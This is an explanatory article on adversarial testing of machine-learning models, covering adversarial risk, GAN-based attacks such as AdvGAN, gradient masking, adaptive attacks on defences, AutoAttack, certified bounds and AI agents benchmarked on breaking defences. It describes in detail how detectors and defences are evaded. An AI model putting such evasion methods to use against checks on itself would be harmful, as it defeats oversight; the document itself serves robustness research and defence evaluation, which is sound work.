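# Testing machine-learning models with adversarial networks: finding where a model breaks and reporting what was found

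## What brittleness is and how one network can test another

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its developers usually judge it on a test set, made up of examples they held back during training. A model can do very well on that set and still fail on an input that is slightly different, or legitimate but unusual. This tendency is called brittleness. Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for such failures. A second network, or a search that steers one, produces inputs meant to make the model fail, and an evaluator (a rule, a person or another network) decides whether each input was a fair test.

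A tester of ordinary software can check the code against its specification. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) point out in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* that machine-learning programs lack complete specifications, or even source code, for some of their critical behaviour. Testers therefore have to search for the places where a model breaks.

"Brittle" is a slightly misleading word. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) says it usually describes a component that works well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them, and disputes both parts. The best image classifiers of the time misread more than one picture in a hundred even on familiar kinds of data, a very poor record by the standards of certified aircraft or car parts. Their accuracy also fell gradually as the pictures grew less familiar. That seems right for a stream of inputs that drifts away from the training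 data, but accuracy can drop suddenly when someone carefully chooses small changes to the inputs.

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness, the opposite of brittleness, as reliable performance under specified changes to the input. These changes include deliberate attempts to mislead the model, as well as sensor noise, bad weather and the passage of time. Testers try to mislead the model even when no attacker exists, because this reveals weaknesses far sooner than ordinary data would.

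### Three numbers that people confuse

Suppose a model *m* receives an input *x* whose correct answer is *y*. A loss function ℓ gives a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse; in the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average error is then

E[ ℓ(m(x), y) ],

where E stands for the average over inputs from some source of data. An ordinary test set estimates this number, and the estimate is only good if the test set resembles the inputs that the model will meet.

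The average can look fine while particular inputs go badly wrong, so Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set a second quantity beside it, which they call adversarial risk:

E[ max ℓ(m(x′), y), over all x′ within distance ε of x ].

For each test input, this takes the worst result that any permitted change could produce, and then averages those worst results. The limit ε has to be small enough that the correct answer stays the same. Computing the maximum exactly is out of reach for most networks, because the number of possible changes is astronomical. What people actually measure is a third quantity,

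E[ ℓ(m(f(x)), y) ],

where *f* is one particular attack and *f(x)* is whatever altered input it came up with.

In a hypothetical test, a model misreads 2 of 100 images, so its average error is 2%. For 60 of the images, including those 2, some permitted change would make the model fail, so its worst-case error within the limits is 60%. An attack finds such a change for only 35 images, so the measured error is 35%. The reported robust accuracy would be 65%, but the true figure is 40%.

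The measured error can never exceed the worst-case error, so the test either gets the model's robustness exactly right or overstates it. The limit ε adds to the overstatement. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) notes that a fixed distance generally covers only part of the inputs that should count, and gives an example of a classifier that looks perfectly robust within the distance but is not robust at all outside it.

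Real figures belong to the third kind too. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 models trained to resist attack. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, classifies 93.6% of ordinary test images correctly, and 75.28% when AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, may shift each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. On the larger ImageNet collection, with half that allowance, thirty such models average 73.12% on ordinary images and 46.69% under AutoAttack. Accuracy against the worst permitted change could be lower than these AutoAttack figures by an unknown amount.

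### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input made or chosen to cause an error in a model. Goodfellow (2018) prefers a similar definition but admits that the field has no agreed one. The term goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who took correctly classified images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. They were able to alter the answer for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, with changes that a person could hardly see.

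Their results on handwritten digits also show why a search is useful. One small network had a test error of 1.64%, but it misclassified every image that the procedure had altered to fool it. The average change was 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. The bad inputs lie close to the good ones, but they occupy small pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

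*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats robustness as a measure of progress separate from performance, because an attacker can often reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to the level of random guessing.

### The generative adversarial network

Szegedy and colleagues ran a fresh optimisation for each image. A network can instead learn to produce inputs, and the best-known way to train one is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced for a different purpose: imitating data. It has two players. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into, say, an image. The discriminator *D* receives an image and returns the probability that it came from the real data and not from *G*. The paper compares them to counterfeiters and police. They play for a single score:

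min over G, max over D:  V(D, G) = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ].

In the first term, *x* is a real image. The logarithm is near 0, its maximum, when *D* gives *x* a probability near 1 of being real, and very negative when that probability is near 0. In the second term, *G(z)* is a generated image and *D(G(z))* is the probability *D* gives it of being real. This term is near 0 when that probability is near 0, and very negative when it is near 1. Training adjusts *D* to raise the total, so *D* learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. It adjusts *G* to lower the total, which *G* can do only through the second term, by producing images that *D* rates as likely to be real.

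In practice, the algorithm updates *D* for one or more steps (one in the original experiments), then updates *G* once, and repeats. Early in training, *D* rejects the generator's crude images so confidently that the second term is almost flat and *G* learns little from it. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest training *G* to maximise log D(G(z)) during that phase, which gives a stronger signal and has the same end point.

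What does *D* learn? For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)),

where p_data(x) says how densely real data fall around *x* and p_g(x) says the same for generated data. Where real images are three times as common as generated ones, *D* returns 3/4. If the generator ever matches the data perfectly, the best *D* returns 1/2 everywhere and the score settles at −log 4. By then the discriminator can no longer tell anything apart.

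### Turning the arrangement into a test

A test keeps the idea of a generator with an opponent and changes what the generator is for. It now looks for an input that solves

maximise ℓ(m(x), y) over x, subject to the evaluator accepting x as valid.

Testing one network with another requires three roles. The target model *m* is the network under test, and the tester keeps its weights fixed during the search. The generator proposes inputs and is rewarded when the target's loss rises. The evaluator decides whether each input belongs to the task and what its correct answer is, and therefore whether the target failed. Without an evaluator, finding "failures" would be trivial, because the generator could propose an image of static, which has no correct answer, and any output would count as a failure.

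In the digit experiment, the generator was an optimisation procedure and the evaluator was little more than a rule: pixel values had to stay in range, the change had to be as small as possible, and the image was assumed to still show the same digit. That assumption is plausible when the changes are small. When a generator produces whole new images or road scenes, someone has to check separately that they are valid, and generated tests often fail this check.

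A GAN's discriminator can't do the evaluator's job, because it is trained only to distinguish real images from generated ones. Its training includes no labels for what the images show, and the formula above has no term for the target model's answer. Suppose a generator produces a smudged digit, the discriminator scores it 0.8, and the target model classifies it as a 7. Whether 7 is wrong depends on which digit the image shows, which the discriminator's score doesn't measure.

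A valid test image can also score low for realism. Suppose an odd but perfectly legible 7 appears once in 100,000 real images, and a generator has learned to produce it once in 100 because the target model misreads it. The ideal discriminator against that generator scores the image at 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.01), or about 0.001. It would reject a valid test because the generator had learned to produce it so often.

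A realism check is also a network, or something built from one, and a search can exploit it. Uesato and colleagues tried this on a detector that flagged images as suspicious when a model of natural images assigned them a low probability. The detector caught 99.7% of adversarial examples from an attack that was not designed to evade it, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary images. When they changed the attack to optimise for both a classifier error and a high probability under the detector's model, the detector caught none of the adversarial examples at the same threshold.

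### What the tester can see

How the generator learns depends on its access to the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Black-box attacks assume minimal knowledge, and perhaps only the ability to send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

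With white-box access, the tester can compute a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the target's loss. A direct search takes a small step in that direction, brings the image back within the permitted distance and repeats. The tester can also train a generator network by passing the same signal back through the target to the generator's weights. With black-box access, the tester can't compute the gradient directly but can estimate it by changing the input slightly in random directions and comparing the outputs, which takes many queries. Alternatively, the tester can build attacks against a substitute model and hope they also work on the target.

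White-box access is normal for a developer checking its own model. Few outsiders have it, but Vassilev and colleagues defend it as a way of testing against the worst-case adversary. More knowledge doesn't guarantee a stronger search, however. One defence that Uesato and colleagues tested compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, a step that has no usable gradient. Attacks carried over from the undefended model left 15% accuracy, while random nudges, which need no gradient, reduced it to 0%.

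### Finding a failure and not finding one

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of the inputs it will meet. A tester who draws 1,000 of them at random expects one failure, but the chance of seeing none is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The tester needs 2,995 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Now suppose 10% of a generator's proposals cause a valid failure. The chance that 20 proposals all miss is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and 29 proposals give a 95% chance of at least one valid failure.

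The calculation for the generator is somewhat optimistic because it treats the proposals as independent. If a generator keeps producing near-copies of one idea, they will tend to all miss together. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed for training. The 10% is the model's failure rate on the generator's proposals. The model still fails on 0.1% of ordinary inputs, and estimating that rate from a guided search requires additional methods.

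The gap can be much wider than in this example. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested simulated humanoid bodies that had learned to stand. With random starting positions, it took a median of 110,000 episodes to find one fall. The team trained a network to predict falls, using records of earlier, clumsier versions of the same agents, and ran only the starting positions it rated most dangerous. The median dropped to 33. For cars in a driving simulator, it dropped from 1,000 episodes to 5. The method depends on the finished agent failing in roughly the same ways as its earlier versions, so it could miss a new kind of failure.

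One valid failure proves that a weakness exists, however it was found, provided the evaluator was right about the input and its correct answer. Anyone with access to the same model can run the input again. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that the model has none. If the model handles 1,000 randomly drawn inputs correctly, its failure rate on that kind of data is probably below about 0.3%. Twenty correct answers on a generator's inputs don't support a similar estimate, because those inputs don't come from ordinary use and the generator may be bad at finding failures.

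In practice, weak attacks have often missed weaknesses that a model already had. In their study of such attacks, Uesato and colleagues examined a defence that cleaned up images before classification and had won a competition against more than 100 attacks. It kept 75% accuracy against adversarial images made for the undefended model. When they attacked the cleaner and the classifier together as a single network, accuracy fell to 0%. A model trained directly on adversarial examples held up better. On the images where one search failed to fool it, a second, quite different search succeeded only 0.2% of the time. This result gives some reason for confidence, though the team calls it far from conclusive.

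In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) distinguish testing, which means observing a system under several conditions, from verification, which aims for a guarantee that rules out failures. Mathematical methods can provide such a guarantee for some networks and within some limits, but they require heavy computation. Most evidence of robustness still comes from searches that found no failures, and this evidence weakens as attacks improve. In January 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues examined 28 open-source tools for running such searches and found that 22 had gone at least 180 days without a change to their main code.

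## A generator trained to fool image classifiers, and what stronger attacks showed

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, built AdvGAN to attack image classifiers. It is a GAN with a third network attached, the target model. The generator receives a real image *x* and returns a faint pattern *G(x)* rather than a new picture. The altered image *x + G(x)* then goes to both the discriminator and the target. One of the target networks belonged to a public contest, and other people kept attacking it until 2021. Their results give some idea of how many failures AdvGAN missed.

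### How the generator learns

The generator's training tries to make this sum small:

L = L_fool + α · L_real + β · L_size

L_fool = E[ ℓ(m(x + G(x)), t) ]

L_real = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(x + G(x))) ]

L_size = E[ max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c) ]

Here *m* is the target model and *t* is a wrong class picked by the tester. L_fool measures how far *m* is from predicting *t*. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a version that reaches zero as soon as *t* has the highest score, so raising that score further doesn't reduce L_fool.

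L_real is the usual GAN score, with altered images in place of invented ones. L_size is the amount by which ‖G(x)‖, the overall size of the change, exceeds a limit *c*, or zero if it stays below the limit. If *c* is 2, L_size is 0 for a change of size 1.5 and 0.6 for a change of size 2.6. The numbers α and β set how much weight realism and smallness get relative to fooling the target. The experiments also capped the change to any pixel at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and at 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10.

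Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator, as in an ordinary GAN, on batches of 128 images. L_fool requires the target's gradient, so training requires full access to the target. Once trained, the generator can alter any new image on its own in a single pass. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox". Excluding training time, the generator produced 1,000 altered images in under 0.01 seconds, while a procedure that optimised each image separately took more than three hours.

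AdvGAN's black-box version sends images to the target and trains a second network, the copy, to reproduce its outputs. The generator then learns to fool the copy. The attack often failed when the team trained the copy only once, on ordinary images. Its success rate against the real target ranged from 30.7% to 87.3% on three MNIST networks, and was 10.3% and 13.3% on two CIFAR-10 networks. A copy can match the target's outputs on ordinary images but not on the altered ones that a generator produces.

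The remedy was to train the copy and the generator in turns. In each round, the generator is trained to fool the current copy. The algorithm then sends the altered images to the target and retrains the copy on the target's outputs, along with the ordinary images. The attack's success rate rose to between 90.1% and 94.0% on MNIST, and to 78.5% and 81.8% on CIFAR-10.

### What AdvGAN could and couldn't fool

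AdvGAN fooled undefended networks almost every time when it was trained using their weights. It fooled a large CIFAR-10 network on 99.3% of images and an ImageNet classifier on all 100 images the team prepared, with no pixel value in those 100 images changed by more than 0.01.

Adding the discriminator raised the success rate on MNIST from 91.1% to 98.3%. With only a plain penalty on the size of the perturbation, the rate was 86.2%. An extra requirement can't help a perfect optimiser, so the discriminator presumably made the generator easier to train.

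Xiao and colleagues also showed 50 online workers pairs of ImageNet-style pictures, an original and its altered version, for two seconds each. The workers chose the altered one as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would give. They were not asked what the pictures showed, so it was still an assumption that the correct answer had stayed the same. That assumption is safe when no pixel changes by more than 1% of its range.

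Defended networks held up much better. The team made altered images for undefended models and tried them on versions defended by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. AdvGAN succeeded on 5.6% to 18.7% of MNIST images and 13.9% to 29.5% of CIFAR-10 images, and it beat both rival attacks in 14 of 15 comparisons. But these attacks were made without knowledge of the defence, so the low success rates don't show how the defended networks would fare against an attacker who knew about it.

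### One defended network, four years of attacks

A better test was already running. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, had trained a digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and invited anyone to attack it. They published the architecture and training code but kept the weights secret. Entrants emailed in altered versions of all 10,000 test digits and received the network's answers. AdvGAN won this stage in September 2017, leaving the network with 92.76% accuracy. In October the organisers released the weights and later opened a second leaderboard, which took entries until 2022. These are some of the results on both:

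| Attack | Weights released? | Date | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many gradient steps, on a sister network with the same training | No | June 2017 | 97.79% |
| Many gradient steps, on three copies trained by the entrant | No | July 2017 | 93.54% |
| AdvGAN | No | September 2017 | 92.76% |
| One gradient step | Yes | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| 100 gradient steps | Yes | November 2017 | 92.52% |
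| 100 gradient steps, 50 random starts | Yes | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Square Attack (random search, no gradients) | Yes | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | Yes | August 2021 | 88.00% |

AdvGAN's images caused 724 errors, and the best later attack caused 1,200. The network would make some of these errors without an attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured 98.53% accuracy on unaltered digits for what appears to be the same network, which means roughly 150 errors. Excluding those, AdvGAN caused about 580 errors and the best later attack about 1,050. The network and the permitted changes to the images stayed the same over those four years.

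Access to the network's weights explains a good part of the gap. A many-step gradient search on a sister network, built and trained in the same way from a different random start, left the secret network at 97.79% accuracy. A similar search on the secret network itself left it at 92.52%. AdvGAN also did better with access to weights. Xiao and colleagues report that it left the contest's public network, which seems to be a sister of the secret one, at 88.93%.

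But access to the weights isn't enough to make an attack strong. A single gradient step with full access did worse than AdvGAN did without it, and a 100-step search did only slightly better than AdvGAN until someone repeated it from 50 starting points. Square Attack's result is more surprising because it uses only the model's output scores, with no gradients. In 2017, an outsider who could query the network freely might have come close to the best result ever recorded. The contest's limit on queries probably held entrants back at least as much as the secrecy of the weights.

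AdvGAN's 92.76% was the best result under one set of rules, but it overstated the network's robustness by at least 4.76 points. The lowest figure anyone has reached is 88.00%, and the true robustness may be lower.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a model has no useful gradient for an attack to follow, although many adversarial examples still exist. One example is the JPEG defence that Uesato and colleagues defeated with small random changes to the image. Masking makes a model look robust when the test was weak, because the tester sees only that the attack failed.

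Rounding alone can cause masking. Suppose a classifier gives the right class a score of 200 and the only other class a score of 0. When it converts these scores to probabilities, the wrong class gets about 10^−87, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss is then exactly zero, so the attack has no direction to move in. Dividing all the classifier's scores by 100 changes these probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier still gives the same answer for every input, but the attack can now use the gradient.

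Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence that had 81.30% accuracy on ordinary images. A strong gradient attack using the usual loss reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, which made the defence look almost perfectly robust. A set of four attacks, including some less sensitive to the size of the scores, reduced it to 40.22%.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, all accepted at one leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on masked gradients. The team found three causes of masking and a way around each.

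Some defences include a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The attacker can run the real step forwards and replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Often the replacement just leaves the image unchanged. For a compression step *h*, *h(x)* looks almost like *x*, so the classifier's gradient at *h(x)* is close enough to be useful. The team calls this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

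Another defence resized and padded each image by random amounts, and its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They had dismissed an attack on a wider range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0% by averaging the gradient over many random draws of the resizing and padding.

A third group of defenses runs a long repeated calculation before classifying. Gradients passed back through hundreds of steps tend to shrink toward zero or grow extremely large. The attacker can approximate that stage with BPDA, or search directly among images that the calculation leaves unchanged.

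Six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy within the limits their designers had set. One of them, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' attack. The new attack reduced the combination to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training kept without the encoding. The two defences that didn't mask gradients both used adversarial training, and the team couldn't reduce their accuracy below what their designers had reported.

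Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One gradient step works better than many.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- A larger permitted change doesn't raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs in its designers' own results. The model's accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model. A model that shows none of the signs may still have obfuscated gradients. The team warned that its list might not cover every case, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers were treating it as a sufficient test.

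### The partial defeat of Defense-GAN

The seventh masked defence used a GAN to protect a classifier. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) trained a generator only on clean images. When a new image *x* arrives, the system searches for the generator input *z* whose output *G(z)* is closest to *x*, and it classifies *G(z)* instead. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points. Samangouei and colleagues hoped that the generator couldn't reproduce an attacker's pattern, so the pattern would be missing from *G(z)*.

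In the reported MNIST results, three white-box attacks cut the accuracy of four undefended classifiers to between 1.7% and 33.1%. With the defence, the same classifiers kept between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy. The designers expected gradient attacks to be difficult because an attacker would have to backpropagate through all 200 steps.

Athalye and colleagues saw a warning sign in these results, because an attack with no limit on the size of its changes had fooled the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time. Such an attack could replace a 3 with a 7, so any success rate below 100% means its search is broken.

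They began by looking for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, solving

minimise over z:  ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is small when the classifier gets the image wrong. They found one for every image they tried. The average change was only 1.46 times what it took to fool the undefended classifier. If the defence always found the closest output, it would hand these images to the classifier untouched, and its accuracy would be 0%.

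The real defence doesn't always find the closest output. Its search often moves the image slightly, which spoiled the attack. The team then used BPDA, treating the whole search as if it left the image unchanged, and reduced accuracy to 55%. Defense-GAN therefore did better in practice than in theory, because of an imperfection its designers would presumably have wanted to remove. That is a strange thing to rely on, and nobody had shown that another attack couldn't push accuracy below 55%.

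Samangouei and colleagues also noticed that changes of 0.3 per pixel, the usual limit, made some images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, hard to classify even for a person. Misclassifying such an image may not count as a failure.

### Attacks designed for one defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies a particular defence and designs the attack against it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether this change had produced better defences, they picked thirteen from three leading conferences, and they got around all of them. The designers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other didn't reply.

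The k-Winners-Take-All defence masked gradients on purpose. In each layer it kept only the largest values and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image could switch many values on or off and make the output jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when combining it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 small random changes to each image. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0.16%.

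A defence called The Odds are Odd tried to detect adversarial examples instead, by adding random noise to an image and checking how the class scores changed. Images pushed just over a class boundary tend to flip back under noise, and images pushed very far past it have unusually confident scores. Standard attacks tend to produce these signs, but an attacker can avoid both. The team picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its scores matched that image's scores. Detection fell from a reported 71.4% to 17%, or to 10% for a more elaborate version of the defence. When the team also averaged over the noise, detection fell to 0%, and the detector flagged ordinary images more often than adversarial ones.

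None of this needed new techniques. Designers had usually reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to their own defence. Some had relied on attacks transferred from a substitute model, which Tramèr and colleagues consider weak because two networks with the same architecture can still differ a lot internally. The sister network in the MNIST contest illustrates this.

The team concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This is a problem for standardized testing, because the result depends on the tester's skill. Designers also have little reason to spend months trying to break their own work.

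### A score that doesn't depend on an attack

CLEVER was an attempt to avoid this dependence. It estimates how large a change an image can take before the model's answer could switch. Let *g(x)* be the model's score for its current answer minus its score for some other class, and let *L* be the steepest slope of *g* anywhere within a distance *R* of the image. No change smaller than

ε = min( g(x) / L, R )

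can make the other class win. If the gap is 2 and the slope never exceeds 10, any change below 0.2 is safe.

The formula gives a guarantee when *L* is known. For a large network it isn't known, so CLEVER measures the slope at random points and estimates the steepest slope using extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values. If the estimate is 4 but the true value is 10, the score will be 0.5, even though the model may fail at a little over 0.2.

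Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. He considered a fragile network with an added first step that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. Rounding hardly changes the network, but it makes the slope zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would sample only zero slopes and rate the network as extremely robust. Because rounding breaks the formula's assumption that the slope has a maximum, Goodfellow replaced the jumps between levels with very short, steep ramps, which random samples would almost never land on. He added that rounding inside a computer can flatten gradients by accident, and that the score doesn't show when this happens.

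CLEVER's designers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They intend the score for developers, who know what is in their own model and can use BPDA to approximate gradients through a staircase function. They tested this on a large ImageNet network with 100 images. The average score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without a masking step, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking didn't inflate it. They also argued that CLEVER avoids some accidental masking because it uses the network's raw class scores and samples many points.

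The reply works for masking that the developer knows about, but a developer who hasn't noticed the masking has no reason to apply the fix. Even with the fix, the result is still an estimate rather than a bound.

### Standard attack suites

Croce and Hein tried something more modest, making the ordinary attack harder to get wrong. They built AutoAttack, the suite used to measure the accuracies that Bunzel collected. Its four attacks have fixed settings, and an image counts as a failure for the model if any of them succeeds.

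Two of the attacks are improved gradient searches. They start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, so the tester doesn't have to choose a step size. One uses the usual loss. The other uses the gap between the top two scores divided by the gap between the first and third, which removes the rounding problem described above. This ratio is 1/2 for scores of 200, 100 and 0, and also for scores of 2, 1 and 0. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the fourth is Square Attack, which works even when gradients are useless.

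Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models without random components. Accuracy was lower than the designers had reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models, and more than 30 for 8 of those. The variety of attacks mattered, because one CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under one of the gradient searches and 0% under the other.

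On what appears to be the network from the MNIST contest, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 88.50%, half a point above the record low. Square Attack, a black-box method, reduced it to 88.56% on its own, while each of the two white-box gradient searches reduced it only to 90.57%. A black-box attack outperforming white-box ones is on the list of warning signs, so the gradients probably obscured some failures even in this well-tested network.

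*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. To keep AutoAttack's results reliable, the leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation loop before producing an output. The last rule would exclude Defense-GAN. The organisers' reason is that no standard test of such defences is trustworthy yet, and they don't claim that the defences can't work. They also worry that designers will tune defences to AutoAttack, so they accept results from other attacks and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

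In early 2021 the top CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard kept 66.56% accuracy under attack, against the 75.28% that Bunzel lists for 2026. That is real progress over five years, but the top model still misclassifies about a quarter of the attacked images. Bunzel also finds that the newest robust models are closer to ordinary ones in accuracy on unaltered images, though the gap remains substantial, especially on data sets with more classes. AutoAttack is still in regular use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, applied it to 1,024 images per model. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test and said designers should add attacks aimed at their particular defence.

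### Certified bounds

An attack can only put an upper limit on robust accuracy, while a certificate puts a lower limit on it by proving mathematically, for each image, that no change within a stated set can alter the model's answer. The slope formula above is a simple certificate, provided that *L* is a proven maximum and not an estimate.

Proofs and attacks are most useful together. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model whose designers had proved that it keeps at least 93.32% accuracy when each pixel may change by up to 0.3. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 93.96%. The model's true accuracy under such changes must lie between these two figures, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain in doubt. No future attack within that limit can push the model below 93.32%, whereas nobody could give such a guarantee for the contest network even after four years of attacks.

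Most certificates are much looser. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that they often understate robustness considerably, especially for models not trained with certification in mind, so they leave certificates out of their leaderboard. The calculations can also be slow. In 2018, Weng and colleagues wrote that exact verification of a single input could take hours on a network of a few hundred neurons. Two years later, Croce and Hein found that provable defences still performed worse than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large.

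The proof also covers only the set of changes it states. A guarantee for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel doesn't apply to a rotated digit, or to a digit with one pixel changed by 0.4. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" aimed at certified defences. A correct proof can't fail inside its set, so an attacker has to go outside it. Whether that matters depends on which inputs the model will receive. Researchers chose small pixel changes largely because they are easy to define.

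### AI agents as attackers

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could write the attacks required if every defence needs its own. They narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code, but most of the code wouldn't run even after a few hours of work. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 tidy versions of known defences, taken from a teaching course.

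An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed limit. It succeeds if the model's accuracy falls below half its ordinary level. The team's agent worked in four stages, much as a human expert would. It got the defended model running, made its gradients usable, tried a single gradient step, and then extended that step to a full search.

The best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences with the full search. It got 31 running, found gradients for 22, and made a single-step attack work on 13. The later failures mostly came from gradient masking, where the agent had a gradient but following it didn't produce a working attack. The agent didn't work out how to fix this. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that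 the old version didn't have.

The teaching versions were easier to break. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24, although it did worse than its successor on the research code. An evaluation that used only the teaching versions would have made these agents look much more capable.

The team cautions that breaking a defence doesn't prove it worthless, since they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings to get it running. Even so, the result bears on the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed procedure suits every defence, but an agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. In March 2025 this worked on 11 of 51 defences, at a cost of $0.51 to $3.74 per defence depending on the model. Agents have improved a great deal since then and can probably break more now.

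## Realistic failures found by searching a GAN's latent space

AdvGAN and the gradient attacks slightly change the pixels of an existing picture. They can't show what happens when a dog turns its head or the sky clouds over, because such changes alter far more pixels than the usual limits allow. To test for them, a tester can train a GAN on real data, without involving the target model, and then freeze the generator. The generator's input is a list of numbers *z*, called the latent vector, and all the possible vectors make up the latent space. The tester searches that space for a vector whose image the target model gets wrong.

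Ideally, every image the search can reach looks like real data, because the generator learned to imitate only real data. Small moves in latent space also tend to change things that people would notice, such as the thickness of a pen stroke or the shape of a roof.

### Searching around a real image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked for failures close to a given real image *x*. That requires the latent vector of *x*, but a generator only runs from vectors to images. They therefore trained another network, the inverter *I*, to run the other way. Its training rewards it when G(I(x)) looks like *x* and when I(G(z)) comes out close to *z*. The search then solves

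minimise ‖z′ − I(x)‖ over z′, subject to m(G(z′)) ≠ m(x),

which means finding the nearest latent vector whose image gets a different answer from the original. The simple version tries 5,000 random vectors within a small distance of I(x) and widens the range in steps of 0.01 until the answer changes. A faster version starts with a wide range and narrows it, which takes about a quarter of the time.

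Neither version needs gradients, so the method works on any model that returns outputs. The team also ran a text version against Google Translate, looking for English sentences whose German translation lost a verb. By their reading, the translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" left out "eating".

On 100 handwritten digits, the average distance to a changed answer was 1.24 for a random forest (a vote among decision trees) with 90.45% test accuracy, and 1.61 for LeNet, a small neural network with 98.71% test accuracy. Across 80 classifiers, the distance tended to rise with accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that testers could use this distance to compare models without labelled data.

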